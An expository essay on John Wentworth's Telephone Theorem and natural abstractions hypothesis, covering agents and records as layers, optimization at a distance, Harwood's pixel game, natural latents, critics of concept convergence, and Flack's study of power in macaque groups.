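The coins seem to violate the data processing inequality, which underlies the Telephone Theorem. The first layer, Y, has 0 bits of information about the source, X, but the next layer, Y′, has 1 bit. The inequality rules out any such increase.

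The mistake is to treat Y alone as the first layer. A layer must separate the source from everything that comes later, and Y does not, because N also reaches Y′ through the agent. N by itself gives no information about X, but Y and N together determine it. The correct first layer is therefore the pair (Y, N). It contains 1 bit of information about X, as does Y′, so the information does not increase.

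The same applies to a laboratory. If a telephone line runs through the shell of air around the building, the shell can be a layer only if it includes the signals in the line. If the layers are snapshots in time, each must include the logbook, the computer's memory and the brain of anyone who heard the click. When every layer includes the agent and its records, the theorem applies to a laboratory just as it does to a sealed box of gas.

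The reader who pointed out that people can ask again about a remark they missed also gave a harder example, in which someone has an insight, loses it, has it again and then writes a book. For a while the insight seems to be in no layer. If the person recovers it from old notes or a half-forgotten memory, or works it out again from the same evidence, then that source was in the layers all along. If they rediscover a general truth, such as a mathematical proof, no information need have passed from the earlier thought to the later one, just as none passed from the uranium in Chicago to the uranium in Moscow.

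The reader proposed a weaker condition, that someone must be able to recover the information. Mutual information with a complete layer already measures this, since it is what a perfect reasoner with access to the whole layer could work out. But the reader was right that something has to do the recovering. If nobody brings N to Y, the bit remains split between them and nobody learns X. The theorem gives an upper limit on what people further along can know, and how close they come to it depends on the agents in between.

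Wentworth counts information as surviving if it is present anywhere in a layer, even if only as an encrypted file in one city and the key in another. Someone without both can no more recover the information than they can the exact path a molecule took an hour ago.

### What the theorem leaves out

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth wrote that most of the concepts people use are summaries of information relevant at a distance. The theorem still holds when the layers contain agents, but it isn't enough to prove this claim about concepts.

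The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many layers, but agents work at finite distances. Von Neumann's memory element, with one error per million steps, still holds 0.989 of its 1 bit after a thousand steps and practically nothing after ten million. Like every record people keep, it works for a finite time and loses its information in the limit, because every real memory eventually fails.

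Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made a similar point in their review of Wentworth's programme, using the example of the turning gear. The gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would wipe out information about it long before that information reached another galaxy. A theory of everyday concepts has to work at distances of a few feet. Wentworth agreed, and later said that extending the theory to finite distances had been harder than he expected. In May 2023 he proposed another theorem as a possibly better foundation, and said the old theorem's most immediate shortcoming was its reliance on infinite limits.

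Lang, who had earlier set out the argument in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, noticed a gap in how Wentworth applied it. The proof fixes one thing to predict, M0, and moves the source of information, Mn, further and further away. But concepts have to work in the other direction, helping people use what they know about one nearby thing, such as a gear, to predict many different things elsewhere. Lang pointed out that the theorem doesn't show that they can safely discard any of the information about the nearby thing.

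For a single chain, part of this gap is easy to close. Layer 6 depends on the source only through layer 5, so a summary of the source that suffices to predict layer 5 also suffices for every later layer. But the summary must suffice to predict everything in layer 5, which agents can fill with unrelated details.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 unstable atoms, each with an even chance of decaying within the hour. Each atom has its own perfect detector, connected to a bell in a different city. Someone needs 1 bit of information about the laboratory to know whether a particular bell will ring, and 1,000 bits to know about all the bells. By contrast, the power station's operator, the accountant and the landlord all need the same number, the laboratory's total energy use. Without agents, distant places mostly depend on the same few facts about an object, but agents can make each place depend on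 a different fact.

The biggest gap concerns the size of the summaries. Wentworth had written as if the Telephone Theorem showed that distant parts of a system interact only through a small number of quantities. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theorem does not establish how many quantities there are. Wentworth agreed, explaining that intuitions from physics had led him to assume that deterministic constraints are few, and that this was arguably not true in general.

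Every reliable record is, to a very good approximation, a deterministic constraint from one snapshot to the next. A stored bit that refresh circuits keep unchanged is one example. A box of gas has only three useful constraints, which encourages the intuition that constraints are few, but digital storage adds a great many more. A rough estimate of the world's digital storage is ten zettabytes (10²² bytes), or about 8 × 10²² bits, which is about three bits for every molecule in a litre of air. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, and much of the storage is empty or holds copies.

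Some of these records describe microscopic events. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has more than an exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes) of disk storage, much of it for the results of individual particle collisions. It sends copies of these results to computing centres in dozens of countries.

Genes also carry many details, though no engineer designed them to. At the usual mutation rate, each person is born with about 75 new single-letter mutations in their DNA. Across the world's population, that is about 600 billion changes. Most began as an accident to a single molecule, and cells go on copying them.

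These numbers are tiny compared with everything that could be recorded. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the digital records amount to less than one bit for every 10²⁷ atoms. The general pattern that almost all microscopic detail stays local therefore still holds. But this does not mean that only a few quantities matter at a distance, and the number that do can grow whenever someone builds more storage.

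### Optimization at a distance

In May 2022 Wentworth used the theorem to describe agents, an approach he called "optimization at a distance". He began with the difficulty of drawing a boundary around an agent. Air molecules constantly hit a person's skin and hair, but few people would call each collision an observation or an action. The boundary also moves, since a driver may identify with the car, and someone who loses a limb stops identifying with the limb. And if any physical effect counted as an action, a rock would be an agent whose goal is to do exactly what it does.

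Wentworth's solution was to count something as an agent only if it steers things far from itself, with many layers in between. When someone plans a party days ahead, the layers are the states of the world on each day until the party. If the Telephone Theorem applies to this chain, the planner can affect the party only through information that survives all those days, such as the date, the place and the guest list. Wentworth defined an agent's actions as the part of this information that flows outwards, and its observations as the part that flows inwards. Collisions with air molecules then don't count, except for their effects on things like temperature and pressure. The exact boundary of the agent also matters less, because roughly the same information crosses every layer nearby.

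Wentworth compared an agent to a phased array, a set of many small antennas whose waves add up at a distant target. Waves from 1,000 antennas deliver a million times the power of one antenna if they arrive in step, but only about a thousand times if they arrive at random points in their cycles. An agent similarly coordinates many small actions so that their effects add up far away.

He also dealt with an objection he had once raised himself. Suppose an agent takes an action A and cares about a distant result X, with u(X) measuring how good that result is. Someone can always translate this into a preference over the nearby actions,

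u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)],

which is the average value of the results that follow if the agent does A. Every agent that steers distant things therefore also counts as optimizing its own actions. But the reverse isn't true, since the rock optimizes its own actions and leaves the rest of the room as it was. Wentworth acknowledged that he had not yet proved that some systems optimize at a distance and others do not. A commenter also worried that if observations consist of the surviving summary, the definition may assume that the agent already has the right concepts.

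Two weeks later Wentworth extended the idea to agents with many parts, such as a company. A cashier in upstate New York does not need to know what happens at station 13 of the company's assembly line in Shenzhen. But if that station spends ten cents more on each item, the cashier must charge about ten cents more. If the line stops for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the shops will sell 10,000 fewer. Wentworth suggested that the quantities linking such distant decisions, mainly money and goods, are what people call resources.

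This explains why most of what happens inside agents stays local, as it does in a gas. The position of an atom in the cashier's arm matters no more in Shenzhen than the position of an atom in a stone. It also explains why planners rely on dates and prices, which remain intact over long distances.

The theorem does not show that the summary has to be small. Wentworth said only that it is typically small, and Chan, Lang and Jenner had challenged the argument for that. If a worker at station 13 finds a crack in one item and sends its serial number to the shop in New York, the shop will take that item off the shelf. If an engineer sends a colleague a terabyte of measurements, the summary includes eight trillion bits. Companies usually send totals because these are cheaper to collect and use, but they can send details when they have a reason, and the theorem does not limit how often they will.

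### Predicting a place that agents affect

Predicting what will happen in a place that agents can reach may require knowing what they want. In the example with the two coins, the agent wanted Y′ to match X. Suppose an onlooker thinks the agent was equally likely to want Y′ to be the opposite of X. Then seeing Y′ leaves the odds for X at exactly 50-50, even if the agent reads N perfectly, because the unknown aim hides X just as N did. If someone tells the onlooker which result the agent wanted, Y′ again provides a full bit of information about X.

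Suppose two laboratories have identical Geiger counters, each next to a sample of radium. In one, the safety officer clears the building after the fifth count in a day. In the other, a student only writes the counts in a logbook. A particle that enters either tube causes the same avalanche and the same pulse. Predicting whether the first building will be empty in ten minutes requires knowing the officer's rule and the day's count so far. If the record shows four, the next count will empty the building, and if it shows none, nothing much will happen. Measuring the radium can't provide this information, because it exists only in the officer's plans and the record.

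A complete description of every atom in the building would include the plans and the record. An observer with only the usual summaries, such as the temperature of the rooms and the mass of the people in them, would have almost no way to predict the evacuation. Deutsch makes the same argument about the Sun.

However, an onlooker may not need every detail of an agent's memory. In Wentworth's password example, an onlooker who wants to predict whether the stored message will change only needs to know that the agent has the password and wants to use it, not the 50 bits themselves. But to predict what the new message will be, they need up to a million bits, which may exist only in the agent's memory.

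## Whether useful concepts depend on the agent

In a building where a safety officer sends everyone home after the fifth count on a Geiger counter, people have a practical use for the concept of a single radioactive decay. People without a counter have almost none. Examples like this suggest an argument against a fixed set of natural concepts:

1. Useful concepts summarise the information that reaches an agent and bears on its aims.
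2. The information that reaches an agent depends on its instruments and its actions.
3. Agents have different instruments and act in different ways.
4. So different agents will find different concepts useful.

The argument works under the existing laws of nature, because adding a physical route, such as a wire from a detector to an alarm, changes which information reaches people. Wentworth has little reason to reject the starting point, since he also treats concepts as summaries of the information that reaches distant places. But the conclusion could be true in two ways. Agents might use different parts of one set of concepts fixed by the world, in which case his hypothesis would still hold. The set itself might instead depend on which agents exist and what they do.

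### A door and an electron microscope

Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI alignment, dealt with a version of this argument in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* (2022). A person across the room from a door can see its shape and material and whether it is open, but gets no information about the jostling of its atoms. If they examine the door with an electron microscope and start making decisions based on what they see, different information reaches them and different information matters. A taxi driver getting directions to the house doesn't need to know whether the door is open.

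Ruthenis did not see this as a problem, because people switch easily between models of the same thing as their task changes. Some agents may not need chemistry, but the choice of models is not arbitrary, and there is only "a very finite number" of good ones. Part of the reason is that the world contains many doors, and a general concept of a door lets people use what they learn about one to understand others.

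This answer works well for general regularities but less well for particular details. Wood consists mostly of long, hollow cells, and two people who examine different wooden doors under a microscope will both find them. But suppose the owner of one door decides to lock it whenever a chosen cell has a crack in it. Everyone who wants to use the door now has a reason to care about that cell. If each microscope image covers a square 10 micrometres across, one face of an ordinary door has room for about 16 billion images, so specifying the right one takes about 34 bits. Knowledge about wood doesn't provide those bits, because they depend on the owner's choice. Even if there are few levels of description, agents can make any of a vast number of individual facts within one level important.

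### Harwood's four conditions

Alfred Harwood argued in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. He began by asking what would count as evidence against Wentworth's hypothesis.

Defenders of the hypothesis can sometimes explain why an agent lacks a concept that others have without giving up the hypothesis. If two otherwise identical systems watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, and only the first develops a concept of blue, defenders can attribute the difference to the cameras. A person from North Sentinel Island, whose people have almost no contact with outsiders, probably has no concept of a laptop because they have never come across one. A tarantula would not acquire a concept of Bulgaria even if it were exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history, because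 it lacks the necessary brain.

Harwood thinks useful concepts also depend on an agent's goals. Mice presumably recognise the vibrations of an approaching cat, and honeybees recognise a dance that shows where the flowers are. Most people recognise neither, because they have no need to. If so, the hypothesis holds only for minds with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. With enough conditions like these, it comes close to what Harwood calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that identical minds will share concepts.

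Mice and people differ in many ways besides their goals, so Harwood devised a game in which only the goals differ. The board is a grid of 6 by 6 squares, each randomly black or white at the start. A player sees the whole board and, at each step, can either move a cursor one square or flip the colour of the square under it. After a million steps, the game awards points and starts again with a new random board.

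Player A gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. Player B gets a point for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the 4 by 4 block in the middle. With enough memory, either player could store a separate instruction for each square in each colour, 72 in all. Harwood requires short programs, so the players have to group the squares. A's program can flip a square if it is white and in the top half, or black and in the bottom half. B's program needs "rim" and "middle" instead.

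Each half of the board contains 10 rim squares and 8 middle ones, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. A board that earns B the full 36 points earns A 18, the average for a random board. Harwood expects A to learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and B to learn "rim" and "middle", although both agents see the board in the same way and have the same memory limits.

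### One set, used in part

Wentworth agreed with Harwood about environments. He said that agents that have to deal with different things may well end up with different concepts, but that this is little evidence for or against the hypothesis. He disagreed about the other three conditions.

Wentworth's example about senses was infrared light. People can't see it, or ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human abilities grew. The astronomer William Herschel discovered infrared light in 1800 through a familiar concept, temperature. He spread sunlight into a spectrum with a prism, put a thermometer just beyond the red end, and found that it warmed up. Wentworth expects that the more two agents' senses differ, the more capable both must be before their concepts converge.

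Wentworth said that one of the clearest ways to prove the hypothesis wrong would be to find that agents with different constraints and goals don't converge on the same concepts, provided their goals reward fairly general abilities and they acquire those abilities. In his account, any environment has a discrete set of natural concepts. A fully general agent has to be able to use nearly all of them, while a narrow or weak one uses only some. Harwood's two players are narrow agents, so their differences don't contradict this account.

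An agent could in principle do without natural concepts, for instance by simulating everything at the quantum level, but Wentworth expects this to take exponentially more computing power or training data. So nearly all highly capable systems should use natural concepts.

The pixel game is also an odd test of this claim because the board has so little structure. The colours start out independent of one another, so knowing some squares doesn't help predict the others. Any grouping by colour has to come from the scoring rule, and a designer could write a rule for any of the 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) possible target boards. In a gas, by contrast, three quantities predict nearly everything that ordinary instruments will measure later. Harwood's example shows that goals can determine concepts in a world with nothing to summarise, but the hypothesis is about worlds with regularities that can be summarised.

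One reader of Harwood's post doubted his claim that a blind and deaf person would form very different concepts. Some people who are deaf and blind follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and throat, and they learn the same concepts as everyone else. Another reader suggested putting both players on one board. Their goals would agree on 18 squares and conflict on the other 18, where each player would keep undoing the other's work. To predict which squares will change back, A would have to learn "rim" and "middle", even though its own score isn't defined in terms of them.

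This shows that agents with opposite goals can come to share concepts. But A needs the concept "rim" only because B is playing. Against an opponent who wanted black and white stripes, A would need "stripe" instead.

The honeybees are a mixed case. Harwood points out that people took years to decode the dance, and only because some of them set out to understand bees. Wentworth thinks the important fact is that they could decode it. One reader separated the general part of the dance from the part specific to bees. People and bees both keep track of distance, but only bees care about the 40 metres or so at which some of them switch to a different dance. Like the safety officer's fifth count, that threshold is something an outsider can learn but could never have worked out from physics.

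### Goals that arrive late

Wentworth hopes to understand AI systems by finding familiar concepts inside them. In the 2024 conversation that began with the position of one gas molecule, Soto worried that if a system developed a goal about some pattern of molecules, its concepts might change to track that pattern, and people looking inside it might not understand what they found.

Wentworth answered that some goals reward broad knowledge. He gave the example of a board game or video game in which players don't find out how to win until late in the game. Until then, it makes sense to gather resources and information and build general-purpose tools, which are likely to help whatever the winning condition turns out to be. Goals like this favour agents that learn many concepts in advance and can pick up new ones when needed.

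In a variant of Harwood's game, a player finds out only after half a million steps which of the two scoring rules applies, and each is equally likely. That leaves plenty of time to tour the board, which takes 35 moves and at most 36 flips. A player that knows only "top half" and "bottom half" scores 36 under A's rule and 18 under B's, an average of 27, while a player that knows both divisions always scores 36. If any of the 69 billion possible targets could come up, the player could not realistically learn the divisions in advance, and would do better to understand rows and columns well enough to follow a new rule when it arrived.

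Wentworth thinks people can grasp almost any natural concept when they need to, although the world is too big for them to keep track of every one. He thinks that if an AI system cared about some molecular pattern, he could probably understand it once he paid attention to it. He expects any AI that is dangerous and highly useful to have the same ability. Such a system would probably already keep track of the most widely relevant concepts, including most general properties of human beings.

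Soto restated the idea in terms of instruments such as thermal cameras, which let agents make new distinctions almost as easily as the ones their senses allow. Whether someone survives might depend on the position of a single electron, so an agent that cares about that person would come to care about the electron too. Schrödinger's box is a similar case, with an atom in place of the electron. As agents add more distinctions, their original senses and goals should matter less. Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments, because the order in which agents learn things might still make a difference.

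The argument is strongest for kinds of things. Anyone can learn what an electron is without learning where any particular electron is. An AI that cared about one particular arrangement of molecules could therefore have a goal that people understood perfectly but couldn't check without instruments as good as the AI's.

### Whether instruments reveal concepts or add them

Stars emitted infrared light before anyone built an instrument to detect it, and they would have kept emitting it if nobody ever had. Radioactive decay also happens whether or not anyone can detect it.

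In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth and his interviewer, Daniel Filan, discussed whether a whale is a fish. Wentworth said that once biologists could read genetic code, evolutionary descent became the natural way to classify animals for most purposes. But for someone who studies the shape of a whale's body, he said, grouping it with fish is still more useful. He described both groups as clusters of similar things, with whales near the edge of each, so new information can change which cluster people use, but the other cluster still exists.

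The actual history supports him better than his account of it does. Carl Linnaeus moved whales to the mammals in 1758 because of features such as their lungs and milk. Two centuries later, genome sequencing put them in the same group, so two very different ways of examining whales led to the same concept.

Some instruments, however, create natural abstractions that would not otherwise exist. In the same interview, Filan described a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting episodes of *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone indoors. Wentworth agreed that his theory gives different concepts in different directions. Different parts of the air in one beam share a great deal of information about the cartoon, and that shared information is a natural abstraction only within that beam.

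Wentworth can accept this without changing his theory, because he says each environment has its own set of natural concepts, and the antennas are part of this environment. The set is then the same for every observer of the house, but it depends on what the people in the house have built. One of Harwood's readers said more generally that the answer depends on what one counts as part of nature. In the pixel game, "rim" is a natural concept whenever B is playing, but only if nature includes the players. In 2022 Wentworth told Filan that his mathematics did not yet explicitly address which agents would converge.

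### When one agent's concept fits another's

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell took up a narrower question about two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two separate regions of a gas. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, Λ, which is a quantity the agent infers instead of observing. Alice wants a guarantee that, whatever quantity Bob chooses, anyone who knows it can work out hers.

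The paper's first condition, mediation, applies to both agents. Once someone knows Λ, learning X₁ must give no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The temperature of a gas does this for regions that are not too close together. The other condition, redundancy, applies only to Alice. Her quantity must be one that she could work out from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

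Temperature also meets this condition, at least approximately, because a thermometer in either region gives nearly the same reading. Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity that meets both conditions a natural latent, and they prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her quantity is a natural latent.

To see why the conditions are enough, suppose Bob's quantity satisfies mediation. Given its value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both functions equal Alice's quantity, which is therefore independent of itself given Bob's. A quantity can be independent of itself only if its value is fixed, so Bob's quantity must determine Alice's.

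The proof that the conditions are necessary uses the case where Bob chooses X₁ itself as his quantity. This choice trivially satisfies mediation because nothing about X₁ remains unknown. Alice's guarantee then requires that X₁ alone determine her quantity. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too, which gives the redundancy condition.

So two agents can think in different terms and still understand each other. In one of the paper's examples, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Bob thinks in terms of the exact bias, while Alice only notes which face came up more often in the first batch. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing the exact bias leaves Bob with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.058 bits about Alice's answer. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

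The players of the pixel game can create an interesting natural latent where there was none before. At the start, the top and bottom halves of the board are independent. Suppose an onlooker sees finished boards and knows that A and B each played half of them, but not who played which. A leaves the top half entirely black and the bottom half entirely white, while B leaves white edges and a black block in both halves. Either half is enough to tell who played, and once the onlooker knows that, neither half gives any further information about the other. "Who played" is therefore an exact natural latent containing 1 bit of information, and it exists only because the players had different goals.

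The theorem doesn't show that natural latents are common. An exact one exists only when two parts of the world are independent apart from some deterministic constraint between them, and Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to give the same probability to every combination of what X₁ and X₂ might do, though they can disagree about everything else.

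This assumption can fail when agents act differently. If A and B each learn only from boards they have finished themselves, A will predict a black top half and B a white rim. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that their concepts match. The onlooker's concept of "who played" would be useless to either of them, because the answer never changes across a player's own boards. Agents with different instruments have a similar problem when one of them can't observe X₁.

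Agents can often resolve the disagreement by comparing their predictions for the same action. A may be able to work out how the board would look if it had played for B's points, and B can do the reverse. If they agree on what would follow from each action, they share a model of the game even though they want different things. But the 2025 theorem covers fixed predictions and does not include the agents' actions. Its guarantee allows small errors in the mediation and redundancy conditions, but Wentworth and Lorell had no such result for small disagreements in the agents' predictions.

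### Why existing minds agree

Many minds seem to share concepts, whatever the theorem guarantees, and *Natural Latents* lists evidence for this. People can communicate through language, and babies learn new words from a few examples. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, contain structures that people can recognise as concepts, and different networks seem to develop similar ones.

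Children learn the word "apple" from one or two apples, so they must have ruled out nearly all the other possible categories before they hear it. Even a picture as simple as Harwood's board has about 69 billion possible versions. A category is a yes-or-no answer for each version, so there are 2 to the power 69 billion possible categories. A child who considered them all equally likely would have to hear the right answer for every version. It is still unclear whether the world narrows down the choice or whether parents and children simply have similar brains.

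In 2026 a critic with a background in theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics gave the second kind of explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum. The critic accepts that AI systems converge but thinks they do so because people supply their data. Vision systems learn from photographs of things people found worth photographing, taken with cameras that record the colours human eyes can see. Language systems learn from text on subjects that interest people. When both kinds of system develop a concept of a car, they may be finding what human photographs and human writing have in common. The systems also share a preference for simple solutions, which comes from how people design and train them.

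On this view, a system that learned only from simulations of quantum mechanics, or from data on the large-scale structure of the universe, might develop concepts that don't correspond to any everyday object. The critic doubts that training one system on all these kinds of data would produce one unified set of concepts, because people would still have chosen the instruments and the measurements. The theories that physicists use at different scales also don't always join smoothly. For example, a theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness along the bright lines on the floor of a sunlit swimming pool. Treating light as waves removes the infinity and adds fine fringes, and describing the whole pattern takes ideas from both theories.

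The swimming pool example is better evidence that a complete set of concepts would be large and untidy than that different observers would disagree about it. Physicists anywhere who looked closely enough at focused light would find the same fringes. The objection about data is harder to answer. If a system learns from human photographs, its agreement with people is weak evidence that an agent with other instruments would also agree. Herschel's thermometer is better evidence because it detected light that people can't see, though the critic would reply that people built thermometers to measure what they already thought worth measuring.

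Other recent work disputes the same inference. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a striking similarity between artificial networks and brains but reject the idea that all sufficiently capable systems converge on universal representations of reality. "Umwelt" is a biologist's word for the world as a particular animal senses it. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts that large networks are becoming more alike, but points out that the usual mathematics only compares networks with one another, and that they converge on a statistic of their data, how often things occur together. Calling that statistic reality is an additional philosophical claim.

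### Variables that animals create by responding to them

With the antennas and the finished boards, people or players put a pattern into the world from outside. In some animal groups, though, a large-scale variable arises because the members keep estimating it and acting on their estimates. *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* (Flack, 2017) describes this in a society of macaque monkeys. The monkeys themselves coarse-grain, meaning they replace many small details with a summary, as temperature summarizes the speeds of molecules.

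Macaques fight often, and the result of any one fight may depend on chance or on which allies are nearby. After enough fights, one monkey may conclude that it will usually lose to another. In a peaceful moment it then gives the other a special signal of subordination. Within a pair, the signal nearly always goes in one direction. Once a monkey has given the signal, the two fight less and it can spend more time near the other. In principle it can also forget the individual fights, because the signal sums them up.

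The monkeys seem to keep rough track of how many signals they receive and from whom. From this each can estimate its power, which Flack defines as how much the group agrees that it can win fights. Fights change from hour to hour, but the distribution of power changes slowly, so it is a better guide to how risky an encounter will be. The monkeys adjust their behaviour to this distribution. For example, when a few individuals have far more power than the rest, they can break up other monkeys' fights at little risk because nobody challenges them.

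Flack also proposes a test of whether a group creates such a variable or only reflects something outside it. The conditional mutual information I(S;M|E) measures how much knowing the individuals' behaviour M reduces uncertainty about the large-scale variable S for someone who already knows the underlying facts E. If the underlying facts contribute little to S, the members of the group are "constructing their macroscopic worlds".

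Suppose two monkeys are equally likely to be the better fighter, and let S be the one the group treats as more powerful. If the group picks the better fighter nine times in ten, knowing which monkey fights better gives 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to know S, and the signals supply the remaining 0.47. If the group picks the better fighter only six times in ten, fighting ability gives just 0.03 bits and the signals supply 0.97. In the second case, someone who measured both animals' muscles would learn almost nothing about which one had power, and would have to watch how the others treated them.

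Flack places power in macaques somewhere between these extremes. Power is loosely connected to fighting ability but partly results from the group's own behaviour, and a share price is related to a firm's underlying value in the same way. A slowly changing variable can keep guiding behaviour even when it is a poor summary of the underlying facts, because everyone adjusts to it. Flack expects such a system to fail eventually if the summary is bad enough.

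The monkeys' agreement about power also reinforces itself. As they build up similar records of fights and signals, their estimates of power become more alike. They then behave more alike, which makes power easier to estimate. Flack treats a rise in I(S;M|E) over time as a sign that a new level of organisation is forming.

Power therefore resembles the speed of a turning gear in that two biologists who watched different members of the group could reach similar conclusions about who had power without sharing the monkeys' goals or senses. Unlike atoms in a gear, however, the monkeys estimate power and change their behaviour accordingly. The biologists' agreement is good evidence that power is a real feature of the group, but no evidence that it would exist if the monkeys stopped responding to it.
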